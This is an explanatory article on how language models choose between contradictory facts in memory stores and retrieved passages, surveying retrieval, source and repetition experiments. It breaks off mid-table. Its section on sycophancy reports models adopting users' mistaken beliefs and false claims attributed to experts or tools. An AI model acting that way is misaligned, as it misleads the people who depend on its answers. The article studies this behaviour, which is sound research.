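# How Language Models Choose Between Contradictory Facts in Memory

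## Stored facts, contradictions and what counts as newer

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learned to do this from a large body of writing, and its training stopped on some date, so it doesn't cover later events. It also doesn't cover anything that was never public, such as how one company has set up its servers. Developers therefore give the model a written record to consult, which may hold facts about a user, notes from earlier sessions, or findings that several programs share while they work on one project. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, and the record is its memory, or *store*.

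Memory stores accumulate contradictions because facts change, agents misread documents, and usually nobody corrects the old entries. A model that answers from such a store will sometimes have two notes in its context that cannot both be right.

In an invented example, three agents share a memory store. On 3 March, Agent A looks up a billing service's limit on requests per minute, misreads the page and records 100. The true limit has always been 600. Agent B copies the wrong number into two more notes for its own work. On 20 March, Agent C tests the service and records 600, but nobody deletes the earlier notes.

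| Note | Agent | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 March | The billing service allows 100 requests a minute. |
| 2 | B | 5 March | Import job: stay under the billing service request limit of 100 a minute. |
| 3 | B | 6 March | Billing service summary: request limit 100 a minute, support by email. |
| 4 | C | 20 March | The billing service allows 600 requests a minute. |

Notes 2 and 3 appear to support Note 1, but Agent B never checked the figure, and all three notes come from the same misreading. On 25 March, someone asks, "What is the billing service request limit now?"

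### From note to answer

The wrong figure can come from any of four steps. First, an agent writes an entry to the store. When a question comes in, a component called the *retriever* selects a few entries. The software then puts these in some order in the *context*, which is all the text the language model is given when it answers. Finally, that model, called the *reader*, answers the question.

In the example, the first writing error occurred when Agent A recorded 100. Errors can also occur later, because many stores don't simply append each new entry. The software decides whether to add it, replace an older entry with it or ignore it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a small model overwriting a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while a larger model of the same family kept the fact about the car. Such an error goes unnoticed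 until somebody asks about the car. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) separates two ways in which replacement fails. The software may not recognise that two notes concern the same fact, which leaves both active, or it may wrongly match notes about different facts, so that a current value is lost. Replacement can also miss copies. A store that replaced Note 1 with Note 4 might well leave Agent B's notes unchanged, since, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), systems that replace a fact rarely re-examine the summaries and plans based on it.

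A retriever can fail by leaving out the relevant fact. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, the store contained the fact that a woman called Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The retriever instead returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the correct answer was no.

The prompt layout in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) consists of a short instruction, the retrieved entries and the question. The designer of such a prompt must also choose whether to order the entries from best match to worst or from oldest to newest, and whether to show each one's date and author. Using *StaleBench*, a test built on real facts that changed, Murshed (2026) found that reversing the order of the same entries determined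 whether one retrieval method helped or hurt the model reading them.

The last possibility is that the reader has the right note in its context and still gives the wrong answer.

If the answer on 25 March is 100, there are at least two possible explanations, and they call for different repairs. Either the retriever didn't supply Note 4, or it did and the reader used the other notes instead. Yuan and colleagues call these *retrieval failure* and *utilization failure*. They combined three ways of writing a store with three ways of searching it, and asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, with five entries in the context each time. Retrieval failures occurred on 11 to 46 percent of all questions, depending on the combination, and utilization failures on 4 to 8 percent.

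That looks like good news about readers, but it doesn't show how they handle contradictions. The study covers one model and one collection of conversations, and Murshed objects that broad recall tests like this one dilute the problem of outdated facts. Its count of retrieval failures also includes cases where the store lacked the needed detail, which are really writing failures. *AMemGym* (2026), another test of long conversations, counts writing failures separately and found that both kinds grew as the conversations went on. A reader that copes with five compatible notes may do much worse with a *contaminated context*, which holds both the current value of a fact and a *stale* value, one that a later entry has replaced. Scores on final answers can hide this contamination because, as Deng and Sinchaisri point out, a model that happens to pick the right value gets the same mark whether or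 not the stale value was also present.

### How a retriever ranks notes

Most retrievers rank entries by one of two methods, or a mixture.

Similarity search relies on an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The retriever computes the cosine of the angle between the question's arrow and each note's arrow by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means the texts are unrelated. The retriever passes the notes with the highest values to the reader model.

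Keyword search is older, and its standard formula, BM25, adds up points for each word of the question that occurs in a note. Words that are rare across the store add more points than common ones, and a second occurrence of a word in the same note adds less than the first. BM25 also lowers the scores of long notes, which would otherwise match too many questions just because they contain more words.

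BM25 gives Notes 1 and 4 exactly the same score for the question about the limit. The notes have the same length and differ only in one number, and the question contains neither number, so both share the same words with it. Their order then depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. Agent B's copies score higher than either note because they contain the words "request limit" and Notes 1 and 4 do not. If the retriever passes on three entries, the copies take two of the places and either the original error or the correction takes the third, so the reader may never see the corrected figure of 600.

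Similarity search has much the same problem. The arrows for Notes 1 and 4 are nearly identical, partly because embedding models represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested thirteen of these models on telling texts apart by numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Representing numbers better would not solve the problem, though, because the person asking does not know the number and so cannot include it in the question. The word "now" separates the two notes, but it is a condition on time, which neither method checks. Murshed calls such questions *value-agnostic*, and similarity search ranked an outdated entry first for just over half of those in *StaleBench*.

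Old notes can be easier to retrieve than their corrections, which people often make offhand. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a runner who tells an assistant that their best time over five kilometres is 27:12, and months later mentions in passing that they beat it with 25:50. When the assistant is asked for the runner's personal best, a retriever tends to return the earlier message, because it states the time as a plain fact in words close to the question.

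### Text against training, text against text

A model's *prior* is the answer it would give from training alone. Retrieved text can contradict the prior, which creates a *text-against-training conflict*. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and then receives a passage naming Matt Garman as chief executive from June 2024. Research papers mostly call this a context-memory conflict, where "memory" confusingly means what the model learned in training, not the store.

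Notes 1 and 4 are in a *text-against-text conflict*, usually called inter-context conflict, meaning that two retrieved passages contradict each other, whatever the model learned before. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses both technical names and a third, intra-memory conflict, for a model whose own knowledge yields different answers when someone rephrases the question. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and deliberate misinformation among the causes of text-against-text conflict.

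One question can involve both. If the billing service were a famous public one, and web pages from before the training cutoff gave its limit as 60, the reader would have a prior of 60 to weigh against three notes with 100 and one with 600. For a private service, the prior is usually only a guess based on what such limits tend to be.

### Updates and corrections

Suppose the limit really had been 100 until the company raised it on 20 March. The four notes could have the same wording, but Note 4 would then be an *update*, a new value for a fact that was true when Agent A recorded it and has since changed. In the original example, Note 4 is a *correction*, a new value for a fact that was wrong from the start.

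The distinction between updating and revising recorded facts is older than language models. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) defines an *update* as a change made because the world has changed, and a *revision* as one that takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. A correction is a revision that overturns a recorded fact. Logicians had already drawn up rules that any rational revision should obey, for instance that the new fact must follow from the revised set. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed that those rules need drastic changes to describe updates.

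The current limit is 600 whether the change was an update or a correction, but the limit on 10 March was 100 if it was an update and 600 if it was a correction. A correction is also a reason to check Agent A's other notes, while an update doesn't make them any less reliable.

Few stores record whether an old value was replaced because the fact changed or because the value was wrong from the start. Qin and Lu's system can mark an old value as *superseded* or *contradicted*, where *contradicted* means that it was recorded wrongly. The system also links each value to the one it replaced, which is meant for cases where a later value is withdrawn. If a store has a client's budget at $30,000, a later message raises it to $50,000, and a week afterwards the user withdraws the $50,000 as a mistake, the right answer is $30,000, the oldest figure in the store. Tests of memory include few such cases.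 Murshed's *StaleBench*, for example, excludes corrections that name an earlier statement as wrong, so a good result on it shows only that a method can handle updates.

### Three meanings of "newer"

The rule "go with the newest note" is ambiguous, because "newest" can mean last in the context, latest by date label, or last written to the store, and these can be different notes. In a slightly changed version of the example, Agent B composed Note 3 on 6 March without a network connection, and the note reached the store only on 22 March. The retriever lists entries from best match to worst, and Note 1 happens to come last. The newest note is then Note 1 by position in the context, with 100, Note 4 by date label, with 600, and Note 3 by order of writing to the store, also with 100.

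Memory software relies on one or another of these meanings of "newer" and doesn't always make clear which. Murshed scrambled the date labels and the order of arrival separately. Methods that sort by date failed when the dates were wrong but were unaffected when entries arrived out of order. Methods that let each arrival overwrite the previous one showed the opposite pattern. Deng and Sinchaisri used a store that keeps the latest arrival and sent it 30 percent of their sequences of changes in the wrong order. The share of questions for which the reader got the current value, with no stale value or fact about a namesake beside it, fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the changes by when people had stated them undid the loss.

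Even a correct date label can be ambiguous. Database designers distinguish *valid time*, the period in which a fact was true, from *recording time*, when the database stored it. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) treat the two as one for simplicity in *LEDGER*, a memory system for programming agents. They acknowledge that when a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", the system gives the migration the date of the message. When a fact corrects an earlier error, the gap between the two times can be as long as the error lasted. For example, the limit of 600 has been valid all along, but its date label is 20 March.

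The newest entry, in any of the three senses, is not always the right one. *LEDGER* ranks sources by trust, and Islam and colleagues trace one fact through its rules. On day 1 a user states that a service runs on version 14 of the database PostgreSQL. On day 3 the system reads a project document that gives the version as 12. Documents rank below users, so the system files the claim for audit and never retrieves it. On day 9 a migration log shows version 16, which becomes the current value because logs rank equally with users. Under this ranking, a newer document cannot displace a user's older statement, even when the document is right.

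### What a good answer would be

The right response to a contradiction depends on its cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the response people would expect in each case. If some sources are out of date, the answer should follow the recent ones and may mention the others. If a source is simply inaccurate, the answer should disregard it. If opinions or research findings really do conflict, the answer should report the dispute neutrally. In practice the causes are hard to tell apart, and there are few examples of corrections to learn from. Of the 458 search queries that experts labeled for the paper, 62 involved outdated information and only 5 involved misinformation.

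For the billing service, a good answer is 600. Agent C's note has a later date, which favours 600, but it doesn't explain the difference, so a careful answer would add that three older notes have 100. If Agent C had added "tested today, the earlier figure of 100 is wrong", the reader could give 600 without hedging. The three-to-one majority for 100 should count for very little because two of the three notes are copies, but the reader can only know this if the notes record where Agent B got the number.

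If the notes also lack dates and authors, nothing in the context shows which figure to prefer. The model should then give both figures and say that the notes conflict. *Who's Who* (2024), which introduces a test of conflicting sources, recommends this openness over letting a model choose by its own biases. Qin and Lu build the same idea into the memory store. When two messages name different rooms for a meeting and there is no reason to prefer either, their system keeps both and marks the fact as contested until a later message resolves the conflict.

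## Experiments that set retrieved text against what the model learned in training

The prior is the easiest influence on an answer to isolate, because researchers can measure it before they give the model a passage. In the standard experiment, they first ask the model a question with nothing else in the context, called a *closed-book* question, and record its answer. They then find or write a passage that supports a different answer, and ask the question again with the passage in the context. Finally, they count how often the model repeats its first answer, gives the passage's answer, or gives a third answer.

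The usual summary of these counts is the *memorization ratio*, introduced by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. If *p_o* is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and *p_s* the share on which it gives the substitute answer from the passage, then

memorization ratio = *p_o* / (*p_o* + *p_s*).

In one of their tests, the model kept its original answer on 17 percent of questions and gave the substitute on 47 percent, so the ratio was 17/64, or about 27 percent. The ratio leaves out the other 36 percent of questions, on which the model gave some third answer. A low ratio therefore means the model rarely kept its original answer, but the model may still have misread the passage.

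### Swapped names and the effect of training

To create contradicting passages, Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer and replaced every mention of it with another name. They tested versions of T5, an early language model, that they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still gave Germany as the enemy. Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions typed into a search engine, kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. Those trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger versions of T5 kept the original answer more often than smaller ones.

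These results suggested that language models tend to keep their learned answers when a passage contradicts them, but the experiment had a weakness. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer the questions without a passage. They kept the questions it answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and many of those questions, or similar ones, had been in its extra training. The effect was strongest on these questions, so it came partly from answers the model had learned in that training.

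Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found a second reason that readers fall back on memory. Longpre and colleagues had trained their reader with one retrieved passage per question. A single passage often lacks the answer, so a reader trained that way scores better by relying on memory. Chen and colleagues used a reader that can take in 100 passages at once. On Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the answer for 48.5 percent of questions, compared with 88.7 percent for a set of 100. When the researchers replaced the answer with another name in every passage that mentioned it, the memorization ratio was 14.1 percent for the reader trained and tested on one passage and 3.6 percent for the one trained and tested on 100. On a set of quiz questions, the ratio fell from 34.8 to 8.5 percent.

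A reader trained on 100 passages but given only one in the test had a ratio of 1.5 percent on Natural Questions, so the number of passages in the test was not the main cause. How much a model relies on its prior depends partly on how it was trained, so a figure from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Chen and colleagues also changed the name in only some of the passages, so that the context contained both answers. The reader model then tended to give the answer that matched what it had learned in training, and its confidence hardly dropped despite the contradiction.

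### Coherent passages, and passages on both sides

Replacing a name in a passage often leaves other details that point to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is reasonable given the mention of the monument.

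Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write each contradicting passage from scratch. One presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a government website. The researchers also tested the models' original answers more carefully. They asked each model for its closed-book answer and supporting background, and used a separate program to check that the background supported the answer. Then they gave the model its own background as a passage and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question because the original answer wasn't firm. On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, this removed 3.9 percent of GPT-4's answers and 16.6 percent of those from Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model.

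The eight models included the early 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They mostly gave their prior answers when the passages had swapped names, as T5 had done, but mostly gave the passages' answers when the passages were coherent. With two coherent passages that contradicted the prior answer and none that supported it, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 3.7 percent for ChatGPT.

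When the context contained one passage supporting each answer, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4 percent, and it reached about 80 percent on questions about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits existing beliefs. That description is fair for GPT-4 but less so for the other models. A reader with no preference would score 50 percent, and the eight models ranged from 43 percent (ChatGPT) to 65 percent (GPT-4). On a second dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the range was 50 to 87 percent. The design also has a confound, because the model itself wrote the passage supporting its prior answer and may have favoured familiar wording as well as a familiar answer.

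### Real documents that correct a wrong prior

In most of these experiments, what the model had learned in training was right and the retrieved passage was false, so a model that rejected the passage was often right to do so. People who build memory stores usually have the opposite case in mind, where the model is wrong or out of date and the retrieved text is meant to correct it.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when a real document contradicts their memory. The researchers took six collections of questions paired with documents, asked the questions without the documents, and kept only those where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document. Then they supplied the document. Three open models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, repeated their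 old answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each switched to the correct answer about 77 percent of the time. Most of the remaining errors, about 21 percent of all answers, were new wrong answers, so misreading the document was a far more common problem than repeating the old answer.

The few cases where the model kept its wrong answer despite the document matter more for a memory store than their number suggests. In many of them, the wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a model that had learned Beyoncé as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show still answered Beyoncé when the document named Coldplay as the headliner and her as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32 to 88 percent of the documents where the model kept that answer, but in only 5 to 28 percent of all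 documents.

To test whether seeing its wrong answer in the prompt makes a model more likely to keep it, Kortukov and colleagues added that answer after the words "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept its old answer in 12.5 percent of cases on Natural Questions, up from 1.4 percent. For Mixtral-8x7B, the figure on a collection of quiz questions rose from 6.2 to 16.1 percent. Blanking out the wrong answer where it already appeared in a document lowered the figures by less than two percentage points. Some of the rise may come from putting any second candidate answer before the question, regardless of what the model learned in training. Still, a context that contains the old answer also presents a second candidate, and does so without a label marking it as unrelated.

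*ClashEval* (2024) tested the same models on some questions where only the answer learned in training was right and others where only the retrieved passage was right.

| Model | Kept its prior when only the prior was right | Followed the passage when only the prior was right | Followed the passage when only the passage was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
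| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The models date from 2024 or earlier. They accepted correct passages at nearly the same rate but differed much more in how often they accepted wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted wrong passages about twice as often as Claude Opus. A sixth model, Llama-3, kept a correct answer learned in training only 20.8 percent of the time.

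Every model in the table followed passages more often when they were right, although it wasn't told which were right. Models are probably less sure of their priors when those are wrong, and false passages may contain details that don't fit the rest of what the model learned. Either could explain the difference and would help reconcile the early studies, since Kortukov and colleagues used true documents against wrong priors, while Longpre and colleagues used false and often clumsy documents against right priors.

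### How the task changes the result

All of these studies asked the model to answer questions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, held the facts fixed and varied the task. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) and GPT-5.2, a commercial model from December 2025. They counted an answer as a model's prior only if the model gave it consistently across several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternative.

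Each question then came with a passage that agreed with the model's prior answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible contradiction gave the gravity of Mars as the cause, and the absurd one gave a dance party.

When the task was only to copy the sentence that answered the question, contradictions made almost no difference, and some models did slightly better with absurd passages. But every model did worse with passages that contradicted its prior when it had to answer in its own words using only the passage. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, had the largest loss, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

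Telling GPT-5.2 to do the reverse, ignoring the passage and using its own knowledge, also failed. It gave the expected answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent when the passage was absurd and 33.7 percent when the passage was plausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not the pattern. The questions came from collections in which two or more answers have real support, so a model that switched to the plausible rival answer disobeyed its instructions but did not necessarily state a falsehood.

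The task most like reading from a memory store gave the model two passages, one supporting what it had learned in training and one contradicting it, with no instruction about which to trust. The right response was to report both answers. This was still hard for a commercial model at the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd, no better than the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 60.2 and 67.1.

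The same stale note can therefore do an agent more damage in some tasks than in others. An agent that copies a request limit from a note into a settings file will probably copy whatever the note contains, and what it learned in training offers little protection. An agent that must judge whether a plan will overload the service has to combine the note with what it learned about such services, so that knowledge can help or interfere more.

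Many studies use a language model to grade free-text answers, but Sun and colleagues also found that what the grader learned in training can affect its marks. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. A model answered from the passage, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less well than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by using multiple-choice questions, as Xie and colleagues had done.

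### Who makes the claim

A claim in a memory store usually comes with some sign of where it came from, such as a user's remark, a line from a manual or the output of a program. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how much a claim's apparent source changes a model's answer. They used four commercial models released in 2026 or shortly before: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They started from *sycophancy*, which here means a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Researchers commonly explain this tendency as an attempt to win the user's approval.

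In one experiment, researchers took multiple-choice exam questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. They varied only the source of the sentence, which could be the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model itself called. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one that another model rated most likely.

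False claims from every kind of source changed some answers. Experts, reference works and the lookup tool changed far more answers than the user's opinion did, and the user's opinion changed more than an unnamed third party's. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy, which was set at 20, 50 or 90 percent. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. Politeness did not explain the changes, since telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference.

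The models differed widely in how readily they accepted the added claim. In a further test, half of the questions were ones that the model had first got wrong, and for these the added claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When the claim came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 resisted errors but also rejected many valid corrections. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar drawback, because they made a model less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users.

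In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, giving in to a user and accepting a correction from a reliable source seem to depend partly on the same parameters, which may explain why the two go together. Shapira and colleagues looked for the parameters that contributed most to giving in to users, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. On new questions, Llama then gave in 37.5 percent of the time, down from 57.4 percent. Its scores on most ordinary tests barely changed, but it also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the parameters. When they repeated the search using only claims from external sources, about a third of the parameters they found were the same.

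Software often passes notes from a memory store to the model as tool output, which was among the most persuasive sources in the study. In the billing example, Agent A's misreading and Agent C's test result would both reach the model this way. The wording of a note can add to the effect. A user's report that a tool had returned an answer swayed most of the models nearly as much as the tool's own output, so a phrase like "according to the documentation" may add weight even when the agent misread the documentation. The experiment could overstate the danger, because the tool's description promised the answer to that exact question, which a search of old notes can't do. The prompts also asked only for the letter of an option, whereas a working agent can reason at length or run a check.

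### Three cases for a store

The effect of the prior on a store that holds an error and its correction depends on which of the two values it matches.

Suppose first that the billing service is famous, and that the company has just raised its limit to 600 after years at 100. The model learned 100 in training, and the stale notes also contain 100, so both its prior and the notes favor the outdated value. This is probably the usual situation for public facts that change, since the old notes and the training text date from the same period. The closest evidence comes from a test by Xie and colleagues. With one passage supporting its prior and one opposing it, GPT-4 chose the answer that matched its prior about two times in three. It still did so half the time when two passages opposed its prior and one supported it. But the passages were rival claims, and none was a dated replacement for another,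 so these figures don't show how often a model would follow a clearly labelled update.

Ideally, a model would trust what it learned in training less for facts that tend to change, such as a request limit, than for fixed ones, such as a birthplace. Models do have some information about which facts are which. *MuLan* (2024) trained small programs to examine the numbers inside a language model as it processed a fact, and the programs could tell changeable facts from fixed ones. It's less clear that this information helps when retrieved text contradicts what the model learned. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) revisited two earlier studies, including *MuLan*, that had reached opposite conclusions about whether changeable facts are easier or harder to override. Until that is settled, a designer shouldn't rely on the model to discount old knowledge by itself.

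In the second case, the limit has always been 600, the model learned this in training, and Agent A misread the page. The prior therefore supports the correction. If the retriever supplies both values, the preference that Xie and colleagues measured favours the right answer. But if it supplies only the misreading, the prior is an unreliable safeguard. In *ClashEval*, even Claude Opus, the most resistant model tested, accepted nearly a third of the wrong passages. A model that relied more on its prior would do better here but worse in the first case.

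A correction that quotes the error, such as "the earlier figure of 100 is wrong", repeats the old value in the context. If that value matches what the model learned in training, the results from Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the mention could make the model slightly more likely to keep it. However, their "Unrelated text" label is a weaker signal than an outright denial, and the denial may well outweigh the effect of the repetition.

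In the third case, the billing service is private and the model has little or no prior belief about it. This is the normal situation for project notes, but the experiments are least informative about it because their designs exclude it. Xie and colleagues discarded every question that a model answered with "unknown" (11 percent of ChatGPT's answers on PopQA), along with every question on which the model's prior belief was unstable. Sun and colleagues also kept only firm prior beliefs. If models give up well-established facts for a single coherent passage, they will presumably accept a lone note about an unknown service almost every time.

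Even then, the model's guess about what is normal can favour one of the values. A true limit of 7 requests a minute might look like a typing error beside a false one of 100, so the model might prefer the false one. When both values look equally ordinary, as 100 and 600 do, the model's training gives it no reason to choose either. The answer then depends on how many notes contain each figure, who wrote the notes, their order and their dates.

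## Experiments on repetition and source

Of the three billing notes that contain 100, two are copies. Basic probability shows how much they should count.

### What a repeated report is worth

Suppose that the limit is either 100 or 600, that both are equally likely at the start, and that any source is right 80 percent of the time. A source then reports 100 with probability 0.8 if the limit is 100, and with probability 0.2 if it is 600. One report of 100 therefore makes 100 four times as likely as 600. Each further independent report of 100 multiplies the odds by 4, so three reports in total give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 percent.

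A copy would contain 100 whether or not the original was right, so it doesn't change the odds. One report and two copies of it still give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

In the billing store, a reader that treats all four notes as independent gets odds of 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, for the wrong value. A reader that counts Agent A's misreading only once gets even odds, 4 to 4, so a small difference in the quality of the evidence can decide which value it chooses. If Agent C's live test is right 95 percent of the time, Note 4 alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for 600, the right value, and the combined odds for 600 are 19 to 4, or nearly 5 to 1. If the reader counted the copies in full, the odds would still favor the wrong value by 64 to 19. The test would have to be right more than 98.5 percent of the time for the odds to favor 600.

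A real limit has more than two possible values, which makes independent agreement stronger. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a general formula. If a source is right with probability *r*, there are *k* possible answers, and the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, then one report should raise the log-odds of its answer against any rival by

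log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) + log(*k* − 1).

When *r* is 0.8 and *k* is 2, the odds are 4 to 1, as before. With ten possible values they rise to 36 to 1, because sources that err independently seldom give the same wrong number, while copies of an error always do.

Many notes fall somewhere between independent reports and exact copies. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study of whether AI systems are conscious, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same agency report would give him slightly better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that had investigated separately.

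Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of such half-dependent reports in an artificial case. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and they varied the correlation in correctness between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source was worth 0.53 of an independent one, and a third was worth 0.18. At 0.6, the values were 0.24 and 0.03. So if Agent B had reopened the documentation before writing Note 2, the note would deserve some weight, because a second reading can catch a misreading, though not an error in the documentation.

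### Repetition against a trusted source

In an early experiment, *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, 5, 10 or 20 passages per question and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones from 2:0 through 2:2 to 0:2. The model tended to give whichever answer more passages supported. Xie and colleagues had found a similar tendency in their tests with mixed evidence. But neither experiment varied whether the passages had separate origins, so a model that weighs independent evidence would have produced the same result as one that merely counts mentions.

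In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the effects of repetition and source. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented 373 entities, such as people, places and products, so that the models couldn't rely on anything learned in training. They then made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail. In one pair, the tables give different dates of birth for a woman called Sarah Kim. The sources were also invented, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a social media user with a random name. Each model saw both tables and had to answer with the letter of one option.

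The researchers first measured the probability that the model gave to answer A when neither table had a source. Then they added the sources and measured it again:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

For example, if A rises from 50 to 70 percent when its table comes from a government office and the other from a social media user, the preference for the government source is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the first or last table would not be mistaken for a preference between sources.

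All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them ranked both government and newspapers above both private persons and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. The models also favoured claims from newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. The same numbers labelled as article IDs made no difference, so large numbers alone did not explain the effect. When the researchers asked the models which source was more credible, the answers usually matched this behaviour but contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons.

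They then set a government office against social media users, usually the most and least preferred sources, and supported the users' answer in three ways:

| What the model saw, besides one government table | Average shift towards the social media answer |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users as its sources | 6.2 points |

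Every model switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government source. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a source. When the text was already repeated, attributing the second table to a different user added only about 4 points. The models showed an almost pure repetition bias, meaning that they preferred a claim because it appeared more often, and this bias was strong enough to reverse their ranking of sources.

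In a further test, Schuster and colleagues let the models answer that the question can't be settled. When neither table had a source, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10 percent, and only one, Qwen2.5-32B, gave it more than 50 percent. Adding sources made little difference to these probabilities for most models.

An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the bias but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. On both prompts, the copy had to match the probabilities that the original model gave for the prompt without repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in the contest between a government source and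 no source by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The training examples used only newspapers and private persons as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source not seen in training.

The researchers measured only the probabilities of the answer letters, so the results don't show how commercial models behave, or how any model behaves when it can reason before it answers. The repetition was also the simplest kind, a whole table repeated word for word. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting. It wouldn't remove Agent B's notes, because the limit is worded differently in each one.

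### Copies, outlets and rewordings

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, did vary the wording. They gave four models false claims about invented people, each supported by short news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 3B and phi4 are small enough to run on a personal computer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial models. The table shows how many of the 80 false claims each model accepted.

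| Reports in the context | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
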